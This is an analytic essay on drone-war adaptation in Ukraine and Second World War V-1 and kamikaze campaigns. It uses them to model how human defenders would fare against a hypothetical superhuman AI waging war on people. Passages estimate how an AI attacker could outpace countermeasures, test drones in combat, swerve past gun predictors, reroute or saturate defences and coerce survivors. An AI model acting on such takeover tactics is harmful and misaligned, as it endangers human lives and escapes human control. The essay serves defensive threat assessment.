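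The quickest of the four rounds began in October 2025, when Russian vehicles started advancing in thick fog, which blinded the daylight cameras on most Ukrainian drones. In early November they broke through around Pokrovsk. Ukrainian units then fitted many of their drones with thermal cameras. Russian gains peaked at about 27 square miles a day at the start of December and fell to four square miles a day by the end of the month. An article for CEPA, a Washington think tank, attributes the decline to the cameras, though changes in the weather and heavy Russian losses may explain part of it. If the article is right, the cycle took about two months, which was possible because thermal cameras were already on sale.

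The contest between interceptor drones and jet-powered Gerans is the best-documented round of adaptation. In February 2026, interceptor drones accounted for more than 70% of the Shaheds shot down over Kyiv (Livingstone, 2026, *Ukraine races to field faster interceptors as Russia hammers its energy grid*). Ukraine's overall interception rate rose from 80.2% in December to 90% in March (Kossov, 2026, *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%*). Russia then launched around 350 jet drones in June and 1,500 in July (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026, *A war of drones*).

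Ukraine stopped 50–60% of Russia's jet-powered Shahed drones over the summer. The rate rose to 66% by October and 77.4% in the week of 22–28 November, according to General Staff figures collected in *How Russia and Ukraine Keep Revising Their Weapons* (Muchitsch, 2026). That week 255 of 1,126 jets got through, about half as many as at the summer rates. Ukraine's answer to the jets is still incomplete after almost five months. In the same week it neutralised 91% of the slower drones, according to *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026). Single raids are a poor guide to progress, since Ukraine had already stopped 84% of the jets in one daytime raid in September, according to *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones* (The New Voice of Ukraine, 2026).

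### Where the time went

The length of the jet round depends on the starting date. An Iranian-made jet Shahed first appeared over Ukraine in January 2024, according to CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran*. Ukraine therefore had two and a half years' warning before Russia used jets in large numbers, and Harasym and colleagues blame its leaders for failing to anticipate them. Russia had also been working on jets long before interceptors came to dominate the defence of Kyiv, so the gap of about five months between that point and the jets' arrival in large numbers understates how long Russia took to respond.

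Ukraine had interceptor designs, and eight companies said in the winter of 2025–26 that theirs were ready for Russia's jet-powered drones. In combat, however, speed alone was not enough to catch one (Mukhina, 2026, *Combat shows speed alone can't catch Russia's jet-powered drones*). Ukraine had not diagnosed the problem correctly or tested the interceptors well enough, so it lost much of the benefit of the warning it had been given.

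Ukraine then had to make enough interceptors. At the start of September, an official said the country had a few hundred interceptor drones that could catch the newest Gerans and needed thousands (Meduza, *Why Russia's jet-powered 'Geran' drones are so hard to shoot down*, 2026). Sources in the defence industry expected a solution within a month. Three weeks later, a new interceptor had made its first kills and was approaching mass production (Katola, *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills*, 2026). But by October, manufacturers said it could take up to six months to build enough interceptors and train the pilots (ABC News, *Drones outpace Ukrainian defenses as manufacturers race to build new interceptors*, 2026).

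In the meantime, the defenders shot down 1,935 jets in September with the aircraft, missiles, guns, jamming and drones they already had, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 4,700 air targets in September* (2026). Some of the later improvement may have come from using these defenses better, rather than from the new interceptors.

Training a drone operator takes three to four weeks, according to a RUSI commentary, and schools can train many at once. Distribution can be very quick. Ukrainian forces shot down a Geran on 15 October 2025, and CSIS found that its satellite receiver had been installed only a week earlier.

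### Whether the cycle really lasts weeks

Estimates of the adaptation cycle in Ukraine, often given as weeks, measure different things. The shortest comes from Oleksandr Yakovenko, whose company makes up to 100,000 FPV drones a month. Replying to a German arms executive who had mocked Ukrainian firms, he described how often those firms revise their products. The Strategist's *Ever-faster weapon cycles* (2025) estimates how long a new technology stays in service, but gives no source for its numbers. Bronk and Watling, in *Mass Precision Strike*, estimate how often a drone needs new software, sensors and radios. Samuel Bendett and David Kirichenko, quoted by CEPA, come closer to describing the full cycle of measure and countermeasure. Schwennesen and colleagues describe the loop from battlefield feedback to improved design.

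| Source | What the figure measures | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Yakovenko | Revisions to a firm's own products | 1 week |
| The Strategist | Service life of a new technology, early 2025 | 4–6 weeks |
| Bronk and Watling | Time between updates to software, sensors and radios | 6–12 weeks |
| Bendett | Development of new drones and defences | 2 weeks to 3 months |
| Kirichenko | Adaptation and countermeasures | Usually a few months; sometimes weeks, as with radio frequencies |
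| Schwennesen and colleagues | Ukraine's innovation loop | 6 months on average |

CSIS also says Russia adapts the Geran in a matter of weeks, but most of the dates it gives are months apart. In November 2023, a Geran was found with a mobile-phone modem taped to its tail. By June 2025, 19 months later, nearly all Gerans carried a standard version of the modem. Ukraine's interception rate for Gerans reached 97% in May 2024, which an apparent Russian technical report attributed to a flaw in the drone's anti-jamming antenna. A corrected antenna layout was in use by January 2025. Another version followed two months later, and a third three months after that.

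The claim that adaptation takes weeks is therefore about right for software and radio settings. Adding or replacing a part across a whole fleet has usually taken months. A new engine can take years. The original Geran airframe, for example, was too weak for jet speeds, so Russia had to redesign it and then rebuild its production lines.

### What a faster cycle is worth

Suppose each side needs ten weeks to answer the other, three of them for design. If an AI designed its answers instantly, its cycle would still take seven weeks, so it would be only 1.4 times as fast. In general, if design takes a share *f* of the cycle and the AI speeds it up by a factor *s*, the new cycle is

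1 − *f* + *f* ÷ *s*

of the old one. With *f* at 0.3, the result can never fall below 0.7, however clever the designer. To go further, the AI has to speed up the other stages. If automated factories and testing cut the other seven weeks to two, the cycle becomes five times as fast.

To see what this gains, suppose the two sides take turns. The AI fields a new drone, the human defenders take ten weeks to answer it, and only then does the AI start on the next one. It has an unanswered advantage for

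defenders' cycle ÷ (defenders' cycle + AI's cycle)

of the time. The last column of the table assumes that 45% of drones get through while the advantage is unanswered and 10% afterwards. Those are roughly Ukraine's figures for jets in the summer and for slower drones in November.

| AI's cycle | Time with an unanswered advantage | Drones getting through, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 weeks | 50% | 28% |
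| 7 weeks (instant design) | 59% | 31% |
| 2 weeks (everything faster) | 83% | 39% |

Instant design alone increases the number of drones that get through by about 10%. Running the cycle five times faster increases it by about 40%, which is serious but far less than five times the damage.

An AI would have no reason to wait for the defenders to answer one change before fielding the next. If each change took the defenders ten weeks to answer, an AI that fielded a new one every ten weeks would always have one unanswered advantage, even though it was no faster than they were. If it fielded one every two weeks, it would have five at any moment, assuming the defenders could work on all five at once. If they had to take them one at a time, the backlog would grow by four every ten weeks.

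Russia already works ahead in this way. It was developing drones that fly at 800 kilometres an hour while Ukraine was still struggling with slower jet drones (Mukhina, 2026, *Russia is building jet drones that fly 800 kilometers per hour*). Ukraine says it is already working on how to stop the faster ones. If a defence is ready in time, Ukraine will not have to adapt as quickly once they arrive.

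However, changes that the defenders have not yet countered can overlap, so their benefits do not always add up. A drone that no longer needs satellite navigation gains nothing from a better antenna for it. The AI would have to keep finding changes that each defeat a different part of the defence, and nobody knows how many such changes exist.

The simple arithmetic probably understates the value of good design in one respect, because it assumes that every design works. Suppose half of the human designs fail, and each failure adds three weeks of design and two of testing. The average human cycle is then 15 weeks. An AI whose instant designs always worked would still need seven weeks, so it would be more than twice as fast as the humans, rather than 1.4 times as fast. The eight makers' interceptors suggest that such failures are common. If a designer had got them right in the winter, Ukraine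 might have been able to start mass production before the jets arrived in large numbers.

A side that adapts faster can also lose to one that produces more. Schwennesen and colleagues judge that Russia innovates markedly more slowly than Ukraine but builds far more of whatever works. Four years of faster Ukrainian innovation have not decided the war.

### How much AI speeds up research today

The largest figures come from software. Anthropic's engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and its model Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026), which cites a securities filing. If drone design sped up 45-fold, the three weeks of design in the ten-week cycle would shrink to about 11 hours. The full cycle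 would still take just over seven weeks, and instant design would save only those 11 hours.

The amount of code is a poor measure of progress. Anthropic also estimated, in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. If that 26% took no time and the rest went no faster, all of the work together would go about 1.35 times as fast. But the share was under 1% in February, so one month's figure is a weak basis for predicting the next year.

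Scientists in other fields report smaller gains. For *AI in Science: Early Insights* (September 2026), Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. In a 40-hour week, that means doing the same work about 1.2 times as fast. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as some stages get easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones such as testing and checking.

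Others see the same pattern. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* describes two AI systems that did the reading, hypothesis-building and data analysis in hours, work that usually takes a research team weeks or months. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and science funders.

This evidence supports the arithmetic, but it comes from people using today's AI, and the survey depends on their own estimates of the time they saved. A superhuman AI might also choose better experiments and need fewer of them, which would make the queue for testing shorter than these scientists' experience suggests.

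### Whether testing could shrink too

Simulation can replace many test flights because the physics of small aircraft is well understood. The AI that beat an Air Force pilot in 2020 had trained on simulated dogfights. Test flights can also run in parallel, so 20 sites can finish 20 one-day flights in a day, as long as no flight depends on the result of another.

An attacker that launches hundreds of drones a day can test changes in combat by flying different versions side by side. To have a good chance of detecting a change that raises the hit rate from 50% to 60%, the AI would need about 390 launches of each version, or 780 in all. At the rate Russia launched long-range drones in November, that would take less than four days. The defenders learn from the same attacks, but they can't choose when the next one comes or what it contains.

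Combat trials have drawbacks, however. The AI has to find out which drones hit their targets, and jamming and restrictions on footage can make that harder. The trials also show the defenders what is coming, as Russia's early jet drones did. An AI could instead test in secret and save a new weapon for one large surprise attack, but it would then have to rely on its simulations.

Simulations are least reliable when the enemy keeps changing tactics. The eight Ukrainian makers had presumably tested their interceptors before calling them ready, and the AI would be in a similar position whenever human crews tried something new.

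Some of the delay in testing comes from rules. Bronk and Watling point out that every change to a drone's payload, navigation, command link or airframe adds to the work of proving it safe to fly. The Strategist cites a Ukrainian mobile repair workshop that took nine months to certify, although its inventors had written the criteria. Russia has saved time by accepting that many of the Gerans it launches are experiments, according to CSIS. Human defenders could relax their rules in a war for survival, though they would still have to worry about interceptors crashing into cities. An AI that did not care about such accidents could skip the safety testing.

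Testing could therefore shrink from weeks to days, at least for the attacker. Manufacturing is harder to speed up. New software can reach every connected drone overnight, but a new engine needs tooling, materials and a supplier, and motors and magnets are already scarce. A two-week cycle seems plausible for software and perhaps for parts that factories already make. Producing a new airframe that quickly would require a robotic industry that does not yet exist.

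### Whether guns escape the race

Guns work whether or not a drone uses radio, so they let defenders avoid the fastest part of the race to adapt, the changes to software and frequencies.

Attackers can still change how the drone flies. Russia sent its long-range drones higher to avoid fire from the ground, according to *Russian Drone Warfare* (2025). Katola reports that faster drones can also cut a mobile gun crew's reaction time from about a minute to as little as six seconds. Both speed and height reduce the time a drone spends in range. Suppose a gun reaches 2 kilometres in every direction. A low-flying Shahed that passes straight over it at 185 kilometres an hour is in range for 78 seconds. At 500 kilometres an hour, it is in range for 29 seconds. If it also flies at a height of 1.9 kilometres, that falls to nine seconds, and above 2 kilometres the gun can't reach it at all.

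Ukraine has answered with turrets that use AI to aim, saving the seconds a human gunner needs to find the target and judge how far ahead to fire. Gunners adapted to much faster targets in 1944, when they learned to shoot down V-1 flying bombs. Better aiming doesn't extend a gun's reach, so defenders need larger guns or missiles for drones that stay high. But flying high makes a drone easier to see on radar, and flying fast requires an engine that Russia needed years to mass-produce. Guns force the attacker to make changes that are slow or make drones easier to detect, and a superhuman designer has the least advantage in making such changes.

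Shelters and nets work in much the same way. Attackers mainly respond to concrete shelters with bigger warheads. Russia went from the original 118-pound Iranian warhead to versions of almost 200 pounds in about three years, and once combined two smaller warheads with a total weight of nearly 230 pounds. The extra weight leaves less room for fuel, so each increase tends to reduce the drone's range.

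Drones can avoid a gun once the attacker knows where it is. Ukrainian analysts think Russia first taped modems to its Geran drones to learn where each one stopped transmitting, so that later drones could fly around whatever had shot it down. Rerouting requires no manufacturing, so an AI could change the routes of a whole attack in minutes. The only quick response is for gun crews to move after they fire. Crews on trucks can do that in a night, but the gun turrets around a power station have to stay where they are.

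## Checking against the V-1 and kamikaze campaigns

The war in Ukraine is still going on, so we can't yet tell from it whether defenders adapt in time. But two campaigns of mass one-way attack in the Second World War can be studied from start to finish. Between June 1944 and March 1945, Germany launched about 10,500 V-1 flying bombs at England. Between October 1944 and June 1945, Japanese pilots flew about 2,550 suicide (kamikaze) missions against Allied ships in the Philippines and off Okinawa. In both campaigns, individual attacks became much less likely to succeed over time. This is encouraging for people facing a superhuman AI only to the extent that the defenders caused the decline.

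### The V-1 over England

The V-1 was a small pilotless jet that flew a preset course and then dived. Most of the figures in the table come from *Air Operations by Air Defence of Great Britain and Fighter Command* (Hill, 1948), Hill's account of the defence he had commanded. The launch totals come from ibiblio's *The Flying-Bomb Offensive*, an appendix compiled from British and German sources. Percentages are shares of the bombs the defences detected.

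| Period | Launched | Detected | Brought down | Reached London |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June – 15 July 1944 | 4,361 | 2,934 | 1,241 (42%) | 1,270 (43%) |
| 16 July – 5 September 1944 | 4,656 | 3,791 | 2,222 (59%) | 1,070 (28%) |
| 16 September 1944 – 14 January 1945 | 1,200 | 638 | 403 (63%) | 67 (11%) |
| 3–29 March 1945 | 275 | 125 | 91 (73%) | 13 (10%) |

The defences improved sharply over the summer, which the averages don't show. On the first full day of heavy attack, in mid-June, they brought down 33 of the 144 bombs that crossed the coast, and 11 of those 33 still fell on built-up London. By the week of 9–15 July they were stopping about half, according to Hawker Tempest, a local history website, though good weather helped. Hill then moved the guns, and results got worse for a week, with 204 of 473 bombs reaching London. The next week was the best so far. By mid-August the defences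 could stop between half and three-quarters of the bombs in any weather, and on 28 August they stopped 90 of 97, with four reaching London.

The defenders therefore needed about ten weeks to master the V-1, and by then most of the harm was done. More than half of the bombs that reached London arrived before the guns moved, and they had already killed about 3,000 people. The adaptation saved lives and houses but did not decide the war, because the attack never came close to stopping Britain from fighting.

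### Why the guns improved

At first, fighters made most of the interceptions, while guns and balloons together stopped only 8–10% of the V-1s. The Air Ministry had expected V-1s to fly at about 6,000 feet, but they came in at 2,000 to 3,000. That was too high for light guns and too low for the mobile heavy guns, whose crews could not turn them fast enough by hand. Pilots chasing V-1s also kept straying into the gunners' fire.

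To hit a moving aircraft, a gunner has to aim at the place where it will be when the shell arrives. A V-1 crossing the coast at 340 miles an hour covered about 150 metres a second. If the shell took five seconds to get there, the crew had to aim 760 metres ahead. New equipment took over most of this work:

- The American SCR-584 radar followed the bomb automatically and measured its position.
- An electrical predictor, a simple computer, worked out where the bomb would be when the shell reached it.
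- Electric motors turned fixed heavy guns towards that point, faster and more smoothly than people could.
- A proximity fuze, a tiny radio set in the shell, exploded the shell when it passed near the target.

Older fuzes detonated the shell after a set time. If the fuze went off a tenth of a second late, a shell moving at 500 metres a second burst 50 metres past the intended point.

The guns had to move before they could use the new fuzes, which were too dangerous to fire over inhabited country. Hill had put the guns in folds of the North Downs, south of London, to shield their radars from German jamming. Allied bombing had since destroyed most of the jammers. On the coast, the radars would pick up fewer echoes from the ground, and most of the flying bombs the guns hit would fall into the sea. A staff officer proposed the move on the morning of 13 July, and Hill ordered it that evening. The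 heavy guns were in action on the coast by dawn on the 17th, after 23,000 men and women had moved with them.

Hill did not ask the Air Ministry first because work on permanent gun positions inland was under way, and he thought a week of consultation would make the move impossible. The Ministry later told him that he should have asked and that he would be personally responsible for the result. The episode shows that a human institution can adapt in four days, but that this speed may depend on one commander willing to break procedure.

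The move probably explains only a small part of the improvement. According to an October 1944 newspaper report in the archive Papers Past, the guns shot down 17% of the bombs that entered their belt in the first week on the coast. On 28 August, their best-documented day, they shot down 65 of the 84 bombs that got past the fighters over the sea, or 77%. The guns stayed in the same position during those six weeks, but the crews received more of the new equipment and learned to use it, and the number of heavy guns on the coast grew from 412 to about 600.

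All of this equipment had been invented before the first V-1 attack. Hill had been hoping for the new radars and predictors since February, and the first arrived in late June. The defenders spent most of the ten weeks on the later stages of the countermeasure cycle: delivering equipment, training crews and moving the guns. If they had still had to invent the radar and the fuze, the Allied armies would probably have overrun the launch sites in northern France before the guns became much more effective.

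### When the attack changed direction

After losing those sites, the Germans launched V-1s from bombers over the North Sea so that the bombs could fly around the guns. Hill moved his guns up the east coast in response, and by mid-October he had 498 heavy and 609 light guns there. By mid-January, they had shot down 321 of the 576 bombs that reached them.

The low share of bomber-launched bombs that reached London exaggerates the defenders' success, because the bombs were poorly aimed. Only about 28% of those that got past the defences reached London, compared with 75% in the first five weeks of the campaign. With the earlier accuracy, about 28% of all the detected bomber-launched bombs would have reached London, the same share as in late summer.

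On Christmas Eve 1944, about 50 bombers launched V-1s towards Manchester, far north of the guns. Thirty of the V-1s came within range of the reporting system, and all of them crossed the coast. Only one reached Manchester, but the attack killed 37 people. Hill admitted that he could not defend the whole coast at once, and that more attacks from new directions would inevitably have had some success. The Germans never tried another attack like it, perhaps because they were short of fuel. They also seem not to have known how few of their bombs were reaching London.

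Germany also fired about 8,000 V-1s at targets on the Continent, according to the military history website Skylighters. The main target was Antwerp, the port that supplied the Allied armies, and the Allies ringed it with guns that used the same kinds of radar and fuze. Missiles caused 14,758 casualties on the Continent, mostly around Antwerp. That total probably includes victims of the V-2, a rocket that no gun could stop, so it is a poor measure of how well the gunners did.

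The last attacks on London are better evidence of what experienced gun crews could achieve, though the attacks were very light. Guns shot down 87 of the 125 bombs detected over four weeks in March 1945, and in the final two days the defences brought down 20 of 21.

### Counting the kamikaze attacks

Unlike a V-1, which could hit a city but not a ship, a kamikaze pilot could choose a ship and steer into it. Timenes (1970), in *Defense Against Kamikaze Attacks in World War II*, reconstructed what happened to the attackers for the Center for Naval Analyses, a research centre that works for the US Navy. He took the numbers of sorties and hits from the US Strategic Bombing Survey, an official study of the air war, and estimated the numbers for the stages in between.

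| | Philippines | Okinawa |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide sorties | 650 | 1,900 |
| Returned to base (estimate) | 65 | 190 |
| Shot down by fighters (estimate) | 263 | 855 |
| Shot down by ships' guns, or missed (estimate) | 148 | 576 |
| Hit a ship or damaged it by a near miss | 174 (27%) | 279 (15%) |

A kamikaze sortie was about half as likely to succeed off Okinawa as in the Philippines. But Japan flew almost three times as many sorties off Okinawa, so the number of successes rose by 60%.

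Other counts of the same campaigns differ, mostly because they measure different things:

- *Sorties.* Two Japanese accounts give 421 and 447 suicide sorties in the Philippines instead of 650, probably because they leave out the Army's.
- *Crash attempts.* The U.S. Navy's *Anti-Suicide Action Summary* (1945) counts only the planes that tried to crash into ships. It gives 326 attempts from October to January, with 120 hits and 57 damaging near misses. Their total of 177 is close to the Survey's 174.
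- *Ships damaged.* Some ships took several hits, so there are fewer damaged ships than hits. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Most Difficult Antiaircraft Problem Yet Faced By the Fleet* gives 130 ships struck or damaged in the Philippines, including 20 sunk.
- *Ships sunk.* Timenes has 22 sinkings in the Philippines and the Navy summary 23. For Okinawa, Timenes lists 23 by type of ship, while the Survey has 25.
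- *Type of report.* For April and May 1945, the Navy had detailed reports of 17 sinkings, but short dispatches reported 25. The detailed reports were still incomplete.

These differences do not change the outcome. In only ten months, kamikaze attacks caused 48% of all damage incidents to US warships in the war and 21% of the sinkings. They sank no battleship, cruiser or large carrier, partly because their bombs were too small. The fleet took heavy losses but still captured both places, so it blunted the attack.

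### How much was the defenders' doing

Timenes estimates that fighters improved only slightly, from stopping 45% of the attackers to 50%. Most of the change came in the last few miles. Of the planes that got past the fighters, the share that missed or were shot down by the guns rose from 46% to 68%. The Navy credited earlier warning, longer-range fire and proximity fuzes, but also the enemy's obsolete aircraft and unskilled pilots.

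The Navy's figures suggest that the pilots mattered a good deal. The guns' success rate against ordinary bombers and torpedo planes was 16% in both the Philippines period and the following three months. If better gunnery were the main cause, that rate should have risen too. The comparison is imperfect because a conventional pilot did not have to fly all the way to the ship.

The improvement also reversed. In April, 27% of the crash attempts hit a ship, but in May 40% did, more than the 37% in the Philippines period. By May, almost all the attacks came at dawn or dusk, when American fighter cover was weakest. The data for both months are incomplete, so the size of the increase is uncertain, but even an attacker short of good pilots could apparently regain some of its effectiveness by changing when it attacked.

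### Pickets, patrols and advice to captains

The Navy put radar picket ships up to about 60 miles off Okinawa to give warning and direct fighters. By mid-April, each station had two destroyers, two fighters overhead and at least one landing craft, which often ended up rescuing survivors. Radar operators nearly always detected enemy planes more than 75 miles away, but the fighters too often failed to find them, partly because radar height readings could be off by more than 1,000 feet.

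The pickets also worked as unplanned decoys, because inexperienced pilots tended to attack the first sizeable ship they saw. In Timenes's breakdown by ship type, carriers drew 15% of the attacks in the Philippines but only about 5% off Okinawa, while the destroyers' share rose from 23% to 37%. Kamikaze attacks sank 12 of the 15 American destroyers lost in the Pacific in 1945. Pitrof (2025), in *The Kamikaze Throughline*, traces the Navy's principle of engaging threats as far out as possible to its early failures against these attacks.

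Carriers took on more fighters and fewer bombers. On 11 April, the main carrier force, Task Force 58, emptied its bombers of fuel and bombs, parked them below deck and kept 60 fighters in the air. On 14 May, fighters shot down 19 of 26 attackers and guns shot down six. The last one hit the carrier *Enterprise* and put it out of action, so the fleet lost the use of one of its most valuable ships despite stopping 96% of the attackers.

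Proximity fuzes made heavy guns far more efficient. In the Philippines, 5-inch guns fired 1,196 ordinary shells for each plane they destroyed, but only 417 shells with proximity fuzes. Even so, smaller guns made almost 80% of the kills, because crews usually opened fire late. Crews later opened fire at an average range of 4,400 yards, when a plane flying at 300 miles an hour was 30 seconds away.

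The cheapest adaptation was advice. Naval analysts compared ships that turned hard under attack with ships that did not:

| | Attackers that hit a turning ship | Attackers that hit a ship not turning |
|---|---|---|
| Large ships | 22% | 49% |
| Small ships | 36% | 26% |

A sharp turn made a ship harder to hit but also made its gunners less accurate, and on a small ship the loss of accuracy apparently mattered more. The analysts advised large ships to turn and small ones not to. They also advised ships to show their side to a plane diving steeply, probably because more guns could then fire at it. If the plane was coming in low, they advised ships to turn their side away to give it a smaller target.

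If the differences in the table came entirely from turning, large ships that followed this advice would have more than halved their risk, and small ships would have cut theirs by over a quarter. But captains had decided for themselves whether to turn, and those with more warning may have been more likely to do so. The advice also took time to spread. The U.S. Navy's *Suicide Attacks*, which has chapters on defence and training, is dated April 1945, six months after the first attacks.

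### Which limits a superhuman attacker would share

| What limited the attackers in 1944–45 | Would a superhuman AI share the limit? |
|---|---|
| V-1s flew straight | No |
| German commanders did not know how few V-1s reached London | Probably not, unless the defenders could hide the results |
| The supply of V-1s, not launch sites, held attacks to about 100 a day | Yes, though its production might be much higher |
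| Allied armies overran the launch sites | Only if the defenders could reach its launchers |
| Many kamikaze pilots had only 30 to 50 hours of training | No, because it can copy good software to every drone |
| Japan was running out of fuel | Yes, if its drones burn fuel and the defenders can cut the supply |

The limits that an AI would escape are mostly limits of skill. The one that helped the defenders most was the V-1's straight flight. The gunnery computer assumed that the bomb would keep its course, and no such computer can correct for a turn that begins after the shell has left the barrel. A drone that accelerates sideways at one *g*, the acceleration of a falling object, will be 120 metres from the predicted point after five seconds, but only 5 metres from it after one second. Swerving would therefore make long-range guns much less effective but have little effect on short-range guns,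 which accounted for most of the kamikaze shot down.

An attacker that learned would also have used the Manchester tactic repeatedly. The defenders needed about a month to build up their guns on the east coast, but an AI could choose a new direction every night.

Better piloting could have increased kamikaze hits only up to a limit. If the attackers off Okinawa had done as well as those in the Philippines, they would have scored about 510 hits and damaging near misses instead of 279. If every plane that got past the fighters had succeeded, the total would have been 855, about three times the actual number. This threefold increase is within the two- to sixfold range estimated earlier for superhuman control. Better pilots would also have flown past the picket ships to the carriers and troopships, so the damage could have risen by a larger factor than the number of hits.

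Neither campaign was much of a test of saturation. A hundred V-1s a day is about four an hour. The largest kamikaze attack had 355 suicide sorties, but they were spread over 36 hours, or about ten an hour. Fighter pilots could land, refuel and go up again between attacks. If an AI had made all 355 arrive within ten minutes, that would have been a very different problem, and little can be inferred about it from the success rates of 1944 and 1945.

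Both attackers were also losing the war already. Allied bombing had removed the jamming that would have kept Hill's guns off the coast. American fighters were better than Japanese ones, and Japan's oil stocks had fallen from about 26 million barrels in 1942 to under 5 million by April 1945. An AI would probably be in a similar position only if people discovered its preparations early and forced it to fight.

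The American fleet also never faced the largest attack Japan prepared. At the end of the war, Japan had 5,350 aircraft ready for suicide missions against an invasion. At the Okinawa success rate, they would have scored almost 790 hits and damaging near misses, nearly three times as many as off Okinawa. The number could have been lower because many were slow trainers. It could also have been higher because the invasion fleet would have been close to land, where American fighters had stopped only about 30% of attackers.

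## Moving from defended sites to whole populations

Hill's guns did well while nearly all the V-1s were heading for one city, but they were in the wrong place when the Germans aimed at Manchester. A country has thousands of places worth attacking, and a successful defense of one is little evidence that it could defend the rest.

### Covering a country

A system that protects everything within five kilometres covers about 79 square kilometres (π × 5²). A country of 600,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Ukraine, would need about 7,600 such systems. Circles leave gaps unless they overlap, so full coverage would take at least a fifth more, or about 9,200.

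The attacker can also concentrate its drones on any one place. Suppose each of the 9,200 systems can stop 50 drones at once, or 460,000 in total. If 100 drones attack a single place and the neighbouring systems are too far away to help, 50 get through. To stop 100 drones wherever they attack, the defenders would have to double the capacity of every system, adding enough to stop another 460,000 drones in response to 50 more from the attacker.

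Warning time changes the sum a great deal, because it lets interceptors fly to where they are needed. An interceptor that flies at speed *v*, with *t* minutes of warning and *d* minutes to launch, can reach

*r* = *v* × (*t* − *d*)

An interceptor drone flying at 300 kilometres an hour covers five kilometres a minute. If it has 12 minutes of warning and takes two to launch, it can fly 50 kilometres, provided its battery lasts that long. Each launch site then covers about 7,850 square kilometres, and the country needs only 76 sites before allowing for overlap. If the defenders have 10,000 interceptors, they can put about 130 at each site, compared with one or two if they had to spread them across 7,600 sites.

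The gain disappears quickly if warning time shrinks, because the area each site covers depends on the square of its interceptors' reach. If defenders detect drones 37 kilometres away, they have 12 minutes before a Shahed-136 arrives, but less than four and a half before a jet drone flying at 500 kilometres an hour does. Against the jet drone, the interceptors can reach only about 12 kilometres, and the country needs roughly 1,300 sites. Gun trucks can move too, but only at road speed, and their crews need to know where the drones are going. An AI could send a swarm towards one city and turn it towards another after the trucks had left.

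Defenders can also choose to protect only cities. If 60% of the people live in cities that take up 2% of the land, about 150 of the five-kilometre systems would cover those cities. The other 40% of the people, and most farms and power lines, would have no protection.

One system per 79 square kilometres is also far too sparse for a city under constant attack. Kherson, a regional capital in southern Ukraine, has about 700 counter-drone systems of various kinds, according to MOST, a local news site. The city covers roughly 136 square kilometres, so if all 700 are inside it, it has about five per square kilometre. Many are probably small jammers, but at that density the 2% of urban land would need around 60,000 systems instead of 150.

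Distance protects some areas that defensive systems don't cover. Russia would need more than 200,000 systems with a five-kilometre range to cover its territory, and it has far fewer. But 57% of the roughly 4,000 drone attacks there in 2025 hit a single border region, Belgorod, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *The war across Russia* (2025). Distance would not limit an AI that had large numbers of long-range drones, or launchers already inside the country.

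### Choosing what to guard when the attacker is watching

If defenders can guard only some places and follow a fixed pattern, the attacker can work out where to go. Security games are a way to calculate a better plan. The defender first decides how often to guard each place. The attacker knows these odds, but not where the guards are on a given day, and chooses the most rewarding target.

Suppose one team can guard either a power station worth 10 or a warehouse worth 5. If it always guards the power station, the attacker destroys the warehouse, for a loss of 5. If the team instead chooses at random, with a two-thirds chance of guarding the power station, the attacker can't predict its choice, and the expected loss falls by a third to 3.3 whichever site is attacked (10 × 1/3 or 5 × 2/3).

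This works only while the attacker has to choose. With two drones it can attack both places, and the team loses whichever one it is not guarding. The team then loses 5 if it always guards the power station, and 6.7 on average if it follows the random plan. Against a very large attack, a defender may do better by protecting the most valuable places openly and all the time.

*Defending a City from Multi-Drone Attacks* (Mutzari, Deb and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a much more complicated game on the street maps of 80 cities. Each point on the map has one value to the attacker and another to the defender. In the standard version, four drones attack and four defend. Each attacker can make up to six moves and four strikes. The defenders can track an attacker after its first strike, and they destroy it if they meet it.

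Mutzari and colleagues' algorithm divides the city into eight neighbourhoods for every defending drone. It solves a one-against-one chase in each neighbourhood, then calculates how often to guard each one. They compared it with a simpler defence in which each drone chased the nearest attacker. When they gave places random values, the algorithm cut expected losses by a factor of 2.8 on average. When they instead used ratings by seven security officials for six cities, the average improvement was only 34%. In one of the six, the simpler defence did better until they made the algorithm's calculation finer.

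These gains require little computation, since the calculation for the largest city took three and a half hours on one processor. The officials gave their highest ratings to power plants, security installations and the offices of national leaders. Hospitals, waterworks and crowded districts came next, and most residential areas were rated far lower. A limited defence that minimises losses according to these ratings will therefore leave most homes unguarded. In a detailed study of one large city, adding defenders protected more of the top-rated places, and the attackers seemed to shift towards the places rated next highest.

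The simulated attackers are weaker than a superhuman AI would be. They fix their routes in advance and never react, and Mutzari and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who could see the defending drones would do more damage. The simulation also assumes that defenders destroy every attacker they meet, and no real interceptor is that reliable. Chasing attackers helps only against drones that strike more than once, because a one-way attack drone is destroyed by the strike that reveals its position. Against one-way drones, the result is useful for deciding where to place defenders beforehand, though an attacker with thousands of drones might not have to choose between neighbourhoods.

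### Three aims with different demands

How much protection a country needs depends on what the attacker is trying to do.

| Aim | What the attacker has to hit | What makes it difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Break the armed forces | Units, bases, commanders and supplies | Many of the targets move, hide and shoot back |
| Collapse services such as power and water | Hundreds or thousands of fixed sites | People repair them, so the attacker has to keep hitting them |
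| Kill most people | Tens of millions of people | They are spread out, and most are indoors |

An AI could win without attempting the third. If it defeated the armed forces, it could control the survivors with threats, and it might need many of them as workers. So the defence could fail even if most of the population survived.

Damaging things is also easier than hurting people. Of the Russian incidents Novaya Gazeta Europe counted in which the drones were not intercepted, 85% caused damage and 34% caused injuries.

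### Kherson under sustained attack

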